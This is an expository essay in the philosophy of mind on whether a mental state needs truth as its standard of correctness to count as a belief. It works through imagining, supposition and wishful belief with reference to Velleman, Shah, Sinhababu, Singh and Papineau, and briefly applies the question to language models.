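# Representation and belief: does a state need truth as its standard of correctness to be a belief?

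## Content, attitude and standard of correctness

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is roughly the state a person is in when she takes something to be the case. The word covers everyday beliefs as well as creeds and considered opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses the examples of believing that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People hold most beliefs of this kind without thinking about them.

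Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief. Bernard Williams remarked in 1973 that belief aims at truth. Normativists develop this into the theory that being subject to a norm, usually truth, is part of what belief is, so that a false belief is defective as a belief. Functionalists instead identify beliefs by what causes them, what they do and how they connect with other states. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, defends a third position, that beliefs have the function of fitting the world but that this function brings no special norm with it. The dispute now extends to language models. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use the truth norm to argue that a model that has only learned to predict text could represent the world without believing anything about it.

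### Information, representation and belief

Hofweber and colleagues oppose a quick argument for belief in language models. According to this argument, a large model reliably answers that the capital of France is Paris, so it knows this, and since knowing something involves believing it, the model believes it. The weak step is the one from reliable answers to knowledge, which they challenge with the examples of a dictionary and animal tracks in fresh snow. Someone who can read the tracks learns which animals crossed the garden overnight, but nobody would say the snow knows this. If people can learn a fact from something, that shows only that it carries the information.

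Representing takes more, because a representation can be wrong. If a prankster presses a fox-shaped stamp into the snow, a passer-by may wrongly conclude that a fox went past, but the mark itself is not mistaken. Fred Dretske's account of representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, might explain the difference. An organism represents that P when it has a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if P holds, and the subsystem is in that state. (A function is what a mechanism is supposed to do because doing it explains why selection or learning kept the mechanism.) Certain marine bacteria, for example, contain magnets that align with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downward, so the magnets guide the bacteria away from surface water, whose oxygen is toxic to them. If such a bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere,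 the same magnet guides it up into the oxygen. The magnet is then in a state it has the function of entering only when safe water lies in that direction, but there is no safe water there. A representational state in this sense has a content, which is what it represents as being so, and it can keep that content when the content is false.

Dretske did not count the bacteria as believers. He thought belief required an integrated set of representational systems, acquired partly by associative learning and ready to guide the organism's behaviour. He regarded how rich the set must be as a question of terminology. Those who define belief by a truth standard hope for a sharper boundary. Dispositionalists doubt that internal representations are what matters. If a visitor from space became a tax lawyer and football fan and behaved in every way as a human believer does, they would call him a believer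 whatever was in his head.

### One content, four attitudes

Content is what a state represents as being so, and attitude is the way a person holds that content. Four people can hold the same content, that the last train has not yet left, with different attitudes. A woman hurrying to the station believes it, her brother supposes it to work out when she would arrive, his daughter imagines it, and a friend expecting the woman for dinner wants it to be true. If the train left ten minutes ago, the content is false in all four cases, but only the woman's state seems to be at fault for that reason. The brother's supposition was still good for his calculation, the daughter's imagining is no worse for it, and the friend's desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

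In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici defines believing that P as being in a state that represents P, involves an acceptance-like attitude towards P, and is cognitive rather than sensory. She adds the last condition because a perceptual state might meet the first two.

Philosophers use "acceptance" for something weaker than the everyday word suggests. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, divide attitudes into cognitive ones, in which a person treats the content as true, and conative ones such as desire, in which a person treats the content as something to be made true. They call what all cognitive attitudes share "acceptance". The brother who supposes that the train is still there accepts this in their sense, though he may be fairly sure it has gone.

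Shah and Velleman argue that belief differs from other kinds of acceptance in how it is regulated and in its standard of correctness. Unlike functionalists, they do not think its influence on action sets it apart, because someone who assumes that p is also disposed to act as if p were true. Evidence and reasoning regulate belief in ways designed to lead to truth, whereas people take up an assumption because it is useful in an argument and drop it when it stops being useful. In addition, a belief is correct if and only if it is true. They do not derive this standard from the way belief is regulated, because how an attitude ought to turn out does not necessarily follow from how a mechanism regulates it. Their evidence for the standard comes from deliberation. A person who wonders whether to believe that p soon finds herself asking simply whether p, and the answer settles whether to believe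 it. Knowing whether p does not settle whether to suppose or imagine that p. They infer that anyone who thinks of an attitude as a belief already applies the standard of truth to it.

### Direction of fit

The woman's belief and her friend's desire differ in "direction of fit". In Elizabeth Anscombe's standard illustration, from 1957, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopping list and the purchases disagree, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective's record and the purchases disagree, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, and desires are like the shopping list. Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of what the two states do. On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p, while a desire that p tends to persist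 and to dispose the person to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply that an experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot road has no tendency at all to stop believing the road is dry. The appearance removes the belief only if the driver takes the appearance to be accurate, and taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, so the account uses belief to explain belief. Even a repaired version would not separate belief from supposing and imagining, which also treat their contents as true and, on Shah and Velleman's view, have the same direction of fit as belief.

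### Two things "correct" can mean

A person who calls a belief incorrect may mean only that its content is false, or may mean that the state itself is defective. In the first sense, the word applies to any state with true-or-false content, including imaginings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* illustrates the difference with the example of black snow. There is nothing defective in imagining that snow is black, but there is something wrong with believing it, even though the content is false in both cases.

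A standard of correctness, in the second sense, is what a state of a given kind must meet to avoid being defective as a state of that kind. A kind of state has a truth standard if a false content is enough by itself to make a state of that kind defective. Some other attitudes, such as supposition, lack this standard even though a false content can cause problems for them. A false supposition may ruin an engineer's calculation, but it is then at fault because it damages the calculation. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician deliberately supposes something false, and the supposition is not defective because it does what the proof requires.

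The common formula that a belief is correct if and only if it is true can be read in both senses. It is trivial in the first and a substantial claim in the second. Whiting, in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, reports a similar warning from Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi that the formula may no longer be a platitude once "correct" is a normative word and "belief" refers to the act of believing rather than to the proposition. Papineau accepts the formula only in the trivial sense, treating "incorrect belief" as a variant on "false belief". He sees nothing wrong with having a false belief about the number of blades of grass on his lawn if he keeps it to himself and never acts on it.

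Papineau denies only that there is a distinctive "ought" about what to believe, beyond moral, personal and perhaps aesthetic reasons for wanting the truth. He still holds that beliefs have a biological function, which is to fit the way the world is, so that a person's desires can select actions that will satisfy those desires. He has no great objection to calling this a norm of functioning, but he insists that it carries no "ought". He compares it with hormones that natural selection favoured because they make people aggressive in competition, since it doesn't follow that people ought to be aggressive.

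"Defective" therefore has a strong reading, on which someone has violated an "ought", and a weak reading, on which a state has failed to perform its function. The weak reading is more useful for monkeys and trained networks, since it is far from clear that any "ought" about belief applies to either. It is also close to the reading Hofweber and colleagues use, because they tie a state's standard of correctness to its function.

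### Truth as a necessary and as a sufficient condition

The thesis that a truth standard marks out belief contains two claims, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels constitutive and individuative.

- **Necessity:** if a state is a belief, then a false content alone makes it defective.
- **Sufficiency:** if a false content alone makes a representational state defective, then that state is a belief.

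Even if truth is the standard of correctness for belief, beliefs need not be mostly true. A false belief is still a belief because the standard applies to it, much as a chess player who cheats a little is still playing chess.

To refute necessity, a critic needs a belief that is not defective for being false. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief (2011)*, a course handout on Velleman's theory, contains a candidate from a philosopher named Rosen. In it, the whole world, people included, came into existence fifteen years ago. Its inhabitants have had time to acquire thoughts about their surroundings, but nothing designed their minds to get things right. They still appear to have beliefs. A defender of necessity can consistently deny that they do, but this is hard to accept.

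A counterexample to sufficiency would be something that has truth as its standard of correctness but isn't a belief. Guesses seem to be one. David Owens observed that a false guess fails as a guess, and people often guess without believing. The defender might restrict the thesis to lasting states, because a guess is an act. Shah and Velleman draw that distinction, though in answer to a different part of Owens's argument.

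Some philosophers argue from sufficiency to necessity. They reason that if the truth standard is the only thing that distinguishes beliefs from other attitudes, then a state without it has nothing to make it a belief. A functionalist has no reason to accept that the truth standard is the only such thing, because functionalists think that causes and effects also distinguish beliefs from other attitudes.

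The argument that language models lack beliefs because their states have no truth standard depends on the claim that such a standard is necessary for belief. If someone argues instead that a model gains beliefs when its developers train it towards truth, they must claim that a truth standard is sufficient for belief, or nearly so.

### How language models learn, and how researchers look inside them

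A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During pre-training, developers run the network on a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. In this report, a pre-trained model is one that has had only this training.

Developers also fine-tune chatbots. They may train the model further on chosen texts or use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to train a second model that scores outputs. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Raters can reward truthfulness, but also helpfulness, brevity or elegance.

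Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers, its internal activations. Researchers study these with probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from the activations. To make a probe, they give the model examples already labelled for that property, such as sentences labelled "true" or "false", and train the classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. They then test it on new examples. Success shows that the activations carry information about the property, as tracks in snow carry information about the animal that made them. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers can change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

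### Three questions for every case

1. Does the state represent? It must have a content that could be false while the state persists. A correlation that an outside observer can exploit is not enough.
2. What would make it incorrect? A false content might suffice. The fault might also lie elsewhere, for example in a supposition's uselessness to an argument, or in a worse prediction of the training data.
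3. Is it a belief? Someone who accepts both halves of the thesis reads the answer off the second question. A functionalist has to look at what produces the state and what the state goes on to do.

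## Imagining that one is a head chef: content without a truth standard

Daniel and Marta are cooks at the same restaurant. Daniel is imagining that he is the head chef, tasting sauces and sending back plates. Marta believes that she is the head chef because she misread an email about somebody else's promotion. Neither of them is the head chef, so both represent something false, but only Marta has made a mistake. If a colleague told them who really got the job, Marta would have a belief to correct, while Daniel could agree and go on imagining.

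Marta's mistake doesn't depend on what it leads to. She may embarrass herself tomorrow by rewriting the menu, but even if she rereads the email at breakfast before she has told anyone, she was still wrong on the bus. Daniel's daydream might also do some harm, such as making him miss his stop, but it would have done the same harm if he really had been the head chef. Even Papineau, who thinks Marta has broken no special "ought" about belief, can say that her belief failed to do what beliefs are for.

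Daniel's imagining is a representational state, since it has a content that is false while the state persists. Its falsehood does not make it defective, so it has no truth standard. People sometimes try to imagine things as they are, but Chasid (2021), in *Belief-Like Imagining and Correctness*, explains that the standard in such cases comes from the person's intention, not from the imagining itself. If Daniel tries to picture the real kitchen and puts the ovens against the wrong wall, he has failed to do what he intended. He would also have failed if he had set out to imagine something false and had accidentally imagined something true.

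### Mistakes inside an imaginary world

Imagining seems to allow for mistakes of its own. Chasid describes a reader, Mary, who imagines that the butler in a murder mystery is the killer, as the early chapters invite her to. When the book reveals that a deliveryman did it, she is surprised, relieved for the butler's family, and inclined to treat her earlier imagining as wrong. In another of his cases, Greg and Eric play a game in which tree stumps are bears. They see what looks like a stump in the distance and imagine a bear there, but when they get closer they find a boulder and call it a false alarm. Neither the murder nor the bear was real, so the mistakes that Mary and the two players correct can't be falsehoods about the real world.

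Kendall Walton, whose theory of make-believe Chasid draws on, held that imagining aims at what is fictional as belief aims at what is true. On that view imagining has something like a truth standard, but the relevant truths are truths in the story or the game. Chasid rejects this view because Mary can reread the mystery, knowing that the deliveryman is guilty, and again imagine that the butler did it so as to enjoy the surprise. If imagining something false in the story were an error in the way that false belief is, her plan to do so would be as irrational as a plan to deceive herself, but there is nothing irrational about rereading a novel this way.

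Chasid himself proposes that people who imagine something implicitly treat their imagining as a belief they hold inside the imaginary world. That belief can be mistaken, but only within that world. If someone imagines a tree that nobody has ever thought of, she thereby adds a believer who thinks of the tree, and Chasid accepts the awkward consequence that what she imagines is false in her imaginary world. The argument from rereading doesn't depend on this proposal, and it is enough to preserve the contrast between Daniel and Marta. It also implies that surprise and revision don't on their own show that a state has a truth standard, which matters for language models that play characters.

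### A supposition that has to be false

To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and calls it N. But N + 1 is also a whole number, and it is larger than N, so N is not the largest. This contradicts the supposition, so she concludes that the supposition is false. She needed it to be false, because valid reasoning from true premises never reaches a contradiction. A student who believed that there was a largest whole number would be mistaken, however useful the belief turned out to be.

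Singh suggests in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth* that if an assumption made for a proof has any standard of correctness, it is how well the assumption advances the proof. If the standard were truth, every false assumption made for the sake of argument would be a mistake. Singh also doubts that imagining has a standard of its own, because people can simply let their minds wander.

Sinhababu (2013), in *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination*, treats this sort of assuming as imagining for a purpose, typically to find out what would follow. (He sets aside the traveller who "assumes" that her plane will be on time and plans around it, since she simply believes it.) He thinks that people who assume a contradiction usually imagine only that a certain sentence is true, and that this is enough for logical deduction. They don't have to picture what the sentence describes, which may seem impossible.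 If he is right, an account of how belief differs from imagining will also explain how belief differs from supposing.

### Velleman's argument by elimination

Marta, Daniel and the mathematician all accept something in Velleman's sense, while a third cook who merely wants to be head chef does not. Acceptance therefore separates belief from desire, but it does not separate Marta's belief from Daniel's imagining, so belief must involve something more. Velleman looked for it in his essay "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), whose argument Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, reconstructs roughly as follows:

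1. If belief doesn't differ from other kinds of acceptance in how it affects action, it must differ from them in how it arises and changes.
2. Belief affects action in the same way as imagining and the other kinds of acceptance do.
3. So belief must differ from them in how it arises and changes.
4. The best candidate for this difference is that mechanisms designed to track the truth produce and revise beliefs.
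5. So being directed at truth is essential to belief.

Velleman once thought that the truth standard followed from being directed at truth in this way. By 2005 he and Shah had given up that view and treated regulation for truth and the truth standard as separate conditions on thinking of a state as a belief.

### The argument from deliberation

Shah and Velleman defend the truth standard by observing that when we ask whether to believe something, we end up asking whether it is true. If Marta hears a rumour that the owner is about to promote her, she can decide whether to believe it only by considering whether it is true.

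Shah and Velleman argue that regulation for truth can't adequately explain this without a standard of correctness. If part of the idea of belief is that beliefs respond to evidence, then anyone who wants to arrive at a belief has to look at the evidence. But whether this explains Marta's deliberation depends on how strongly beliefs must respond. If evidence only has to have some influence, which leaves room for wishful thinking, then Marta could weigh the evidence for the rumour against the pleasure of believing it. In fact, she can't openly treat the pleasure as relevant when she deliberates. If evidence has to exclude every other influence, that would explain her deliberation, but it would also imply that no product of wishful thinking is a belief.

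Shah and Velleman conclude that the concept of belief must include a standard of correctness as well as a description of how beliefs arise. Marta uses the concept when she asks whether to *believe* the rumour, and so she commits herself to considering only whether it is true. Wishful thinking usually happens when the person isn't asking whether to believe something, so the standard need not control it. Shah and Velleman deny that Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet, is a case of deliberating about belief on grounds other than truth. They answer that a person who accepts the wager has so far concluded only that the belief would be good for her, and must still do something to bring it about.

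This argument shows more about what people commit themselves to when they think of a state as a belief than about the state itself. Shah and Velleman hold that toddlers and lower animals have beliefs without having the concept of belief, so a believer need not apply the truth standard. Whoever classifies the state as a belief applies it. Shah and Velleman also deny that applying it states a fact about the state. Their example is a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary, an attitude that has survived some chances of refutation. He might wonder whether this is a belief or a useful fantasy that motivates him in his work. They think no fact settles the question, and that he has to decide whether to hold the attitude to the standard of truth.

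Someone who adds up a long column of figures and gets 1,234 may also treat the total as a hypothesis until she has checked it. If the total is wrong, it is not yet incorrect for her to hold it as a hypothesis, because people have to hold some false hypotheses to test them. Once she stops checking and relies on the total, the stricter standard for belief applies.

Shah and Velleman accept that psychologists who study "belief" are probably studying acceptance that is regulated for truth. This concession limits what an investigator can discover about a particular state. The investigator can find out whether a person or mechanism regulates the state for truth, and on their view nobody should apply truth as a standard of correctness to a state that isn't regulated for truth at all. But there is no further fact about whether the state has that standard.

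### Whether imagining moves people as belief does

Velleman's argument by elimination fails if belief has its own way of affecting action. His main evidence against this is a child who pretends to be an elephant. According to Velleman, the child imagines weighing a ton and having stumpy legs and floppy ears, and acts from inside what he imagines rather than trying to produce a convincing imitation. Velleman also adapts an example of Hume's, in which a man hanging at a great height in a secure metal cage trembles although he knows he is safe. The man might also cling to the bars, which Velleman attributes to his imagining that he will fall, though Van Leeuwen suspects a reflex. In each case, Velleman says, imagining disposes someone to do what would satisfy his desires if the imagined content were true, and belief does the same.

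O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, agrees that the child acts on what he imagines but denies that imagining moves him as a belief would. A child can daydream about being an elephant on the plains of Africa without moving. To pretend, he must also want to act out what he imagines and have beliefs about his real surroundings. To pretend that the elephant is drinking from a pail, he might hang his arm over a chair, using his arm as the trunk and the chair as the pail. For that, he has to believe that he has an arm and that the chair is within reach.

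Velleman might answer that the imagining he has in mind is already about the real arm, and has the content that this arm is a trunk. O'Brien replies that if she came to believe that she was an elephant, she would probably look for a way to resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed, whereas imagining it prompts none of this. She traces the trouble to the phrase "behave as if p were true", which can describe someone who behaves as people do when they take p to be actually true, or someone who behaves merely as if p were true.

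O'Brien removes Velleman's objection to the motivational view, which defines belief by its effects on action, but then raises her own. She thinks there may be representations more primitive than belief that guide action just as beliefs do, in a creature that doesn't regard anything as true. Regarding something as true seems to make a subject answerable to norms of rationality, and she sees no obvious reason why the right effects on behaviour should be enough for that. Her objection therefore gives norms a role again.

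Van Leeuwen separates two claims that Velleman's examples might support. The first is that imagining, like belief, sometimes combines with desire to produce action, which cases of pretence make plausible. The second is that imagining and believing have all the same characteristic effects on behaviour. Velleman needs the second claim to rule out a difference in their effects on action, but Van Leeuwen gives a counterexample. Josh learns that he has inherited one of his uncle's two houses. One has an ocean view and a large yard, and the other is a small inland house in an area with a rat problem. Whichever house he inherits, he vividly imagines having inherited the other. He therefore represents both houses as his in either case, and the only difference is which one he believes is his and which one he imagines is his. If believing and imagining had the same effects, he would do the same things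 in both cases. But he will look for a grill and a surfboard if he believes the beach house is his, and for an exterminator if he believes the inland house is.

On Van Leeuwen's own account, beliefs determine when imaginings can affect action. He remembers a childhood game in which he and his friend Chris fought monsters in a muddy field, with sticks for swords. Chris shouted that he was stuck, and Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. When Chris said that he was really stuck, Van Leeuwen forgot the monsters and went to pull Chris's boot out of the mud. His imaginings guided him only while he believed that he was playing, whereas his beliefs about the field and his friend were available throughout. An imagining couldn't replace the belief that he was playing, because something else would then have to activate that imagining, and so on without end. Similarly, Daniel might shout orders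 across the living room when he plays restaurants with his daughter, but he won't phone the supplier about tomorrow's fish.

Van Leeuwen says he has not refuted the idea that belief aims at truth. He suspects that some version of it is correct, because mental states might not have contents at all if the ways people form beliefs didn't track the truth to some degree. He concludes only that nobody needs the idea to tell belief from imagining. Shah and Velleman had offered a partial defence in advance, writing that even if belief turned out to have its own motivational role, people would not know this just from having the concept of belief. That protects the argument from deliberation, which is about the concept. But the argument by elimination depended on belief having no such role, and O'Brien and Van Leeuwen give good reason to think that it has one.

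### Belief and imagination without an applied norm

Sinhababu argues more directly against the truth standard. He attributes to John Urmson, Lloyd Humberstone, and Shah and Velleman the theory that a representation becomes a belief because someone applies a norm of truth to it, and he argues that applying the norm is not sufficient. In his example, a man decides that it is unjust to imagine that someone loves him when she doesn't, and resolves never to do it. He believes that a certain woman does not love him, but he gets carried away and imagines that she does. He has broken his own rule without coming to believe that she loves him. In a later survey, *Imagination and Belief*, Sinhababu adds that the man might feel guilty while he fantasises, which would be hard to understand if he believed the fantasy. The same applies to supposing. Vera vows never to assume anything false, then forgets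 her vow during a proof by contradiction and assumes the position she wants to refute. She has broken her vow without believing that position.

Sinhababu also argues that a person can have beliefs without applying the norm of truth. Priscilla is a thorough pragmatist who thinks she ought to have whatever representations are most useful, true or not. Oliver has read that positive thinking lowers the risk of cancer, so he has replaced the norm of truth with a norm of optimism. It would be bizarre to say that they have both stopped believing anything. A defender might insist that they still accept the norm of truth deep down, since depressing evidence still gives them depressing beliefs. Sinhababu answers that if habits of thought reveal a person's real norms, then someone who professes the norm of truth but often thinks wishfully must really accept a norm that allows wishful thinking.

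These cases are a bigger problem for Urmson and Humberstone than for Shah and Velleman. The runaway fantasy does not respond to evidence, so it fails Shah and Velleman's first condition. Priscilla is not much of a problem for them either, because other people can hold her beliefs to the standard of truth even if she does not. Sinhababu reads Shah and Velleman as normally letting the subject classify her own state, but they allow exceptions. For example, someone may say he is merely assuming the worst about his medical tests, yet show so little interest in the results that others suspect he believes it.

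Another of Sinhababu's cases is harder for Shah and Velleman. Suppose the man keeps to his rule and imagines that someone loves him only when she really does. His imagining follows the evidence and he holds it to the standard of truth, so it seems to meet both of their conditions. Yet it is separate from his belief that she loves him. Shah and Velleman might reply that the evidence reaches his imagining only through his belief, much as they say that knowledge is regulated for truth only because it involves belief. But to say this, they must already know which of the two states is the belief, and their conditions were supposed to identify it.

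Sinhababu thinks that functional differences are enough to identify it, and gives four.

- **Inference:** beliefs combine with beliefs, and imaginings with imaginings, much more readily than either combines with the other. A man may imagine that his house is on fire and that he is an indestructible superhero, while believing that there is no fire and that fire could kill him. He has both premises for the conclusion that he is in danger, one imagined and one believed, and doesn't draw it.
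- **Perception:** what people see shapes what they believe far more than what they imagine. Someone reading *Macbeth* sees words on a page and believes that they are there, while he imagines three witches around a cauldron.
- **Action:** people act on believed means to their ends, and only in special settings on imagined ones. Even then they hold back, and children who make mud pies don't usually eat the mud.
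- **Assertion:** a man at a party with a friend, asked whether the two of them are dating, may briefly imagine that they are. He will still say no.

He argues that applying a norm of truth could explain at most the last of these. It does not explain the first, because states can combine even if people don't apply the same norm to them. Beliefs combine with desires to produce action, for example, though nobody holds desires to a norm of truth. Nor does the norm explain the second and third. The runaway fantasy ignores perception even though its owner applies the norm to it, while Priscilla, who does not apply the norm, forms beliefs from what she sees and acts on them like everyone else.

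A theory of this kind needs belief and imagination to differ fairly sharply in function, and Susanna Schellenberg has questioned whether they do. Children absorbed in a pretend duel seem to act on what they imagine as spontaneously as on what they believe, and she infers that belief and imagination lie on a continuum. Sinhababu draws on a reply by Sam Liao and Tyler Doggett about a mother who reluctantly joins her daughter's game and ends up wholly absorbed in being a cop. Even then, she is unlikely to call the police department to ask why she hasn't been paid. Her imagining has become more vivid, but it still lacks most of the effects that believing she was a cop would have.

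Sinhababu agrees that truth is the norm of belief, and he regards this as a normative fact that does not depend on anybody's attitudes, as many philosophers regard moral norms. On his view, Marta's belief is defective because it is false, whether or not anyone holds it to that standard. His argument is therefore consistent with both the necessity claim and the sufficiency claim. The man who forbids himself false fantasies is not a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because his personal rule doesn't change the standard for imaginings as a kind of state. But Sinhababu denies that anyone's *applying* the standard turns a representation into a belief. He leaves open whether the functional differences depend on norms in some other way, for instance because beliefs are the states that ought to follow perception.

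### Belief as a commitment

Singh agrees with Shah and Velleman that a truth standard separates belief from the other kinds of acceptance, but he thinks a fact about the concept of belief can't be the whole explanation. Something about belief itself should explain why the concept has this feature. He proposes that to believe p is to represent p as true by making that representation subject to the standard of being correct if and only if p is true. He compares this to committing oneself to another person, which makes one answerable for how one treats them. The commitment in belief is also exclusive, like a monogamous one, so a believer can't hold the same representation to a standard of usefulness instead. A lawyer who takes her client's innocence for granted in court has made no such commitment, so she violates no standard if the client turns out to be guilty.

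Singh uses the proposal to explain why beliefs respond to evidence. People have no infallible access to the truth, so they can honour a commitment to it only by following the evidence. They may fall short through bias or wishful thinking, as people fall short of other commitments. But according to Singh, they cannot keep the commitment while knowingly basing the belief on something they consider irrelevant to its truth.

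Singh can deal with the runaway fantasy, because the man applies his rule to a fantasy that would exist without it, whereas a commitment has to be what makes the representation a belief. Priscilla is a harder case. She says she is committed only to usefulness, so Singh has to say either that she has no beliefs or that she is committed to truth without knowing it. The evidence for a hidden commitment would be that she forms and uses her beliefs as other people do, but Sinhababu can answer that those functional facts already explain why her states are beliefs.

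Singh concedes that his account fits explicit, avowed beliefs best and that it is hard to say how far it extends. He suggests that it might also cover beliefs that people could easily derive from explicit ones, such as a person's belief that he is less than 143 inches tall. This extension would not obviously cover a toddler who thinks there is a biscuit in the cupboard. She has probably never bound her representations to any standard, and she probably has no explicit commitments from which this one could follow. If she believes that the biscuit is there, and her belief is defective when the cupboard is empty, then the truth standard must apply to it for some reason other than her own commitment.

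## A patient who overestimates her chances: belief that is not governed by truth

Irene's doctor tells her that about 30 in 100 people with her illness recover. She understands the figure, and nothing in her test results sets her apart from the other patients. She is nevertheless sure that she will recover, because the thought comforts her. She has paid for a holiday next summer, and when friends ask how she is, she tells them she is going to get better.

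Irene seems to believe this. Her state represents something that may not be so, and she plans and reasons with it. But it persists because it comforts her, and the only evidence she has is against it. If the state is a belief, "belief aims at truth" can't mean that every believer is trying to get things right, or that evidence controls every belief.

The patient may turn out to be right. Her belief that she will recover is defective by a truth standard only if she doesn't recover. Any other fault must lie in how she formed the belief or how she maintains it.

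### Truth as the believer's aim

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen holds that to believe something is to accept it with the purpose of getting its truth value right. Irene has no such purpose, so by this definition her state is not a belief. The definition would also exclude most everyday beliefs, which people form without any purpose. Steglich-Petersen therefore also counts a state as a belief, in a secondary sense, if it is to some degree conducive to the aim of someone who deliberately sets out to form a belief. Irene's state might qualify in this sense if further news could still affect it.

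Velleman allowed that a cognitive system might regulate a belief for truth without the person intending anything. *Truth and the Aim of Belief* (Engel, 2005) quotes Velleman's description of the deliberate case, in which someone asks whether p, wants to accept whichever answer is true, and keeps accepting it as long as nothing counts against it. Irene did not settle her question this way, so for Velleman her state is a belief only if some system in her still regulates it for truth. If none does, it is a comforting fantasy.

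Engel, a normativist, objects that people sometimes aim at comforting beliefs instead of true ones, and that they can believe something without thinking of truth as a goal. He also draws on Owens's comparison with guessing. A quiz contestant wants the right answer, but she can weigh that aim against others and decide when to stop thinking and guess. People can't weigh aims this way when working out what to believe. If someone offered Irene money to believe that she would die, she would have a reason to try to acquire the belief, but she couldn't weigh the money against the doctor's figure in judging whether it was true. Steglich-Petersen replies that people do weigh the aim of belief against other aims. Irene's case gives this reply little support, because comfort influenced her without her ever treating it as a consideration.

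Irene is a clearer example of a problem that Thomas Kelly raised for the view that reasons for belief come from the believer's own aims. She might prefer to have no opinion about her odds at all, but the doctor's figure would still be a reason for her to doubt that she will recover. It is hard to see how her own aims could give her that reason.

### Truth as a norm that applies whatever she aims at

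The normativists Ralph Wedgwood, Nishi Shah and Paul Boghossian treat the "aim" as a metaphor for the truth norm. They hold that a state must be subject to that norm to be a belief, much as a move must be subject to the rules of chess to be a chess move. On their view, the norm applies to Irene even though she is seeking comfort, so she has a belief, and if she dies of her illness, that belief was defective. Engel adds that the norm applies to her whether or not she reflects on it.

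If Irene recovers, she has complied with the norm of truth by luck. Many normativists can still criticise her, because they derive norms of evidence from the norm of truth, as a means of complying with it. Engel prefers a stricter norm, that people should believe only what they know, which he takes from Timothy Williamson and others. Irene doesn't know that she will recover, so her belief is defective whether or not she does. On this view, false beliefs are still always defective, since nobody can know something false, but true beliefs can be defective too.

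Wedgwood argues for the truth norm in two steps. First, necessarily, every true belief is correct and every false one is incorrect. Second, any feature that beliefs have necessarily is part of their essence. Critics dispute both steps. Against the second, they use Kit Fine's example of the set whose only member is Socrates. Socrates necessarily belongs to that set, but belonging to it is not part of what it is to be Socrates. Similarly, even if the truth norm necessarily applies to Irene's belief, the norm might follow from something else that makes it a belief.

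### Truth as the function of a system

Alexander Bird and Conor McHugh attribute belief's aim to a psychological system that operates below the level of intention and whose function is to form true beliefs and revise false ones. Such a system can fail, so on this reading Irene has a belief, but it is defective in the weak sense that something in her mind is not working as it should.

But human minds may also contain a mechanism that persists because it keeps frightened people hopeful. If that mechanism produced Irene's confidence, it would be performing its function. Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, mentions that Sullivan-Bissett takes some beliefs to come from systems without any epistemic function, and places those beliefs outside epistemic norms. If Irene's belief were one of them, it would have no truth standard, so a state would not need one to be a belief.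 A defender of the truth standard could answer that Irene's fear merely interferes with a system whose function is to produce true beliefs. Her behaviour alone doesn't show which description is right, so investigators would have to study the mechanism and its history.

Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, thinks the aim, norm and function readings all run into trouble because each makes some normative property a condition of being a belief. She argues that even a modest property, such as a function, causes problems in that role. She doesn't deny that belief has norms. She wants a strong norm that imposes real obligations and that nobody can opt out of, but she doubts that the nature of the mind can supply it.

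### Can anyone state the norm?

Bykvist and Hattiangadi argue that the obvious ways of stating the truth standard as a rule about what people ought to believe all fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses three of them, which would apply to Irene as follows.

- **She ought to believe that p if and only if p.** This would oblige her to believe every truth, however trivial. Some truths she could not believe even if she tried, for instance that it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining.
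- **If she ought to believe that p, then p.** Suppose she will not recover. It follows only that she has no duty to believe that she will. It doesn't follow that she ought not to believe it, so the principle places no demand on her.
- **She ought to be such that she believes that p if and only if p.** Here the "ought" covers the whole condition, and from the fact that she will not recover, nobody can derive that she ought not to believe that she will.

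Whiting answers that the norm is a permission: a person may believe that p if and only if p. If Irene will not recover, she may not believe that she will, but she may ignore truths that don't interest her. Papineau accepts that this version makes sense and asks only whether it is correct. Engel's formula, that one ought to believe that p only if p, also doesn't require people to believe every truth. But if its "ought" covers the whole condition, it has the same gap as the last formula on the list. Other normativists replace talk of duties with the claim that true belief is good, or that beliefs ought to *be* true, which doesn't imply that the believer can make them true.

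Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that a truth norm could never guide anyone. To apply it, Irene would first have to form a view on whether she will recover, and by then she already has the belief the norm was supposed to guide. Wedgwood and Boghossian reply, and Papineau agrees, that the norm guides people indirectly, through norms of evidence. Before deciding whether she will recover, Irene can find out whether she has consulted experts or considered the alternatives.

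Glüer and Wikforss also doubt that norms can govern something as involuntary as belief. Irene did not choose to be confident and might not be able to stop. This is a serious problem if the norm is an instruction about what to believe. It is less serious if the norm is a standard of correctness, because we can call a belief defective, as we might a blurred photograph, without supposing that the believer could have believed otherwise.

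### Papineau's case against a norm of belief

Papineau gives his own example of a patient, John, whose family is prone to an untreatable cancer. John has the cancer, but he feels well and is confident that he doesn't have it, so he never gets tested. His false belief spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anybody. Papineau says that John has done nothing wrong.

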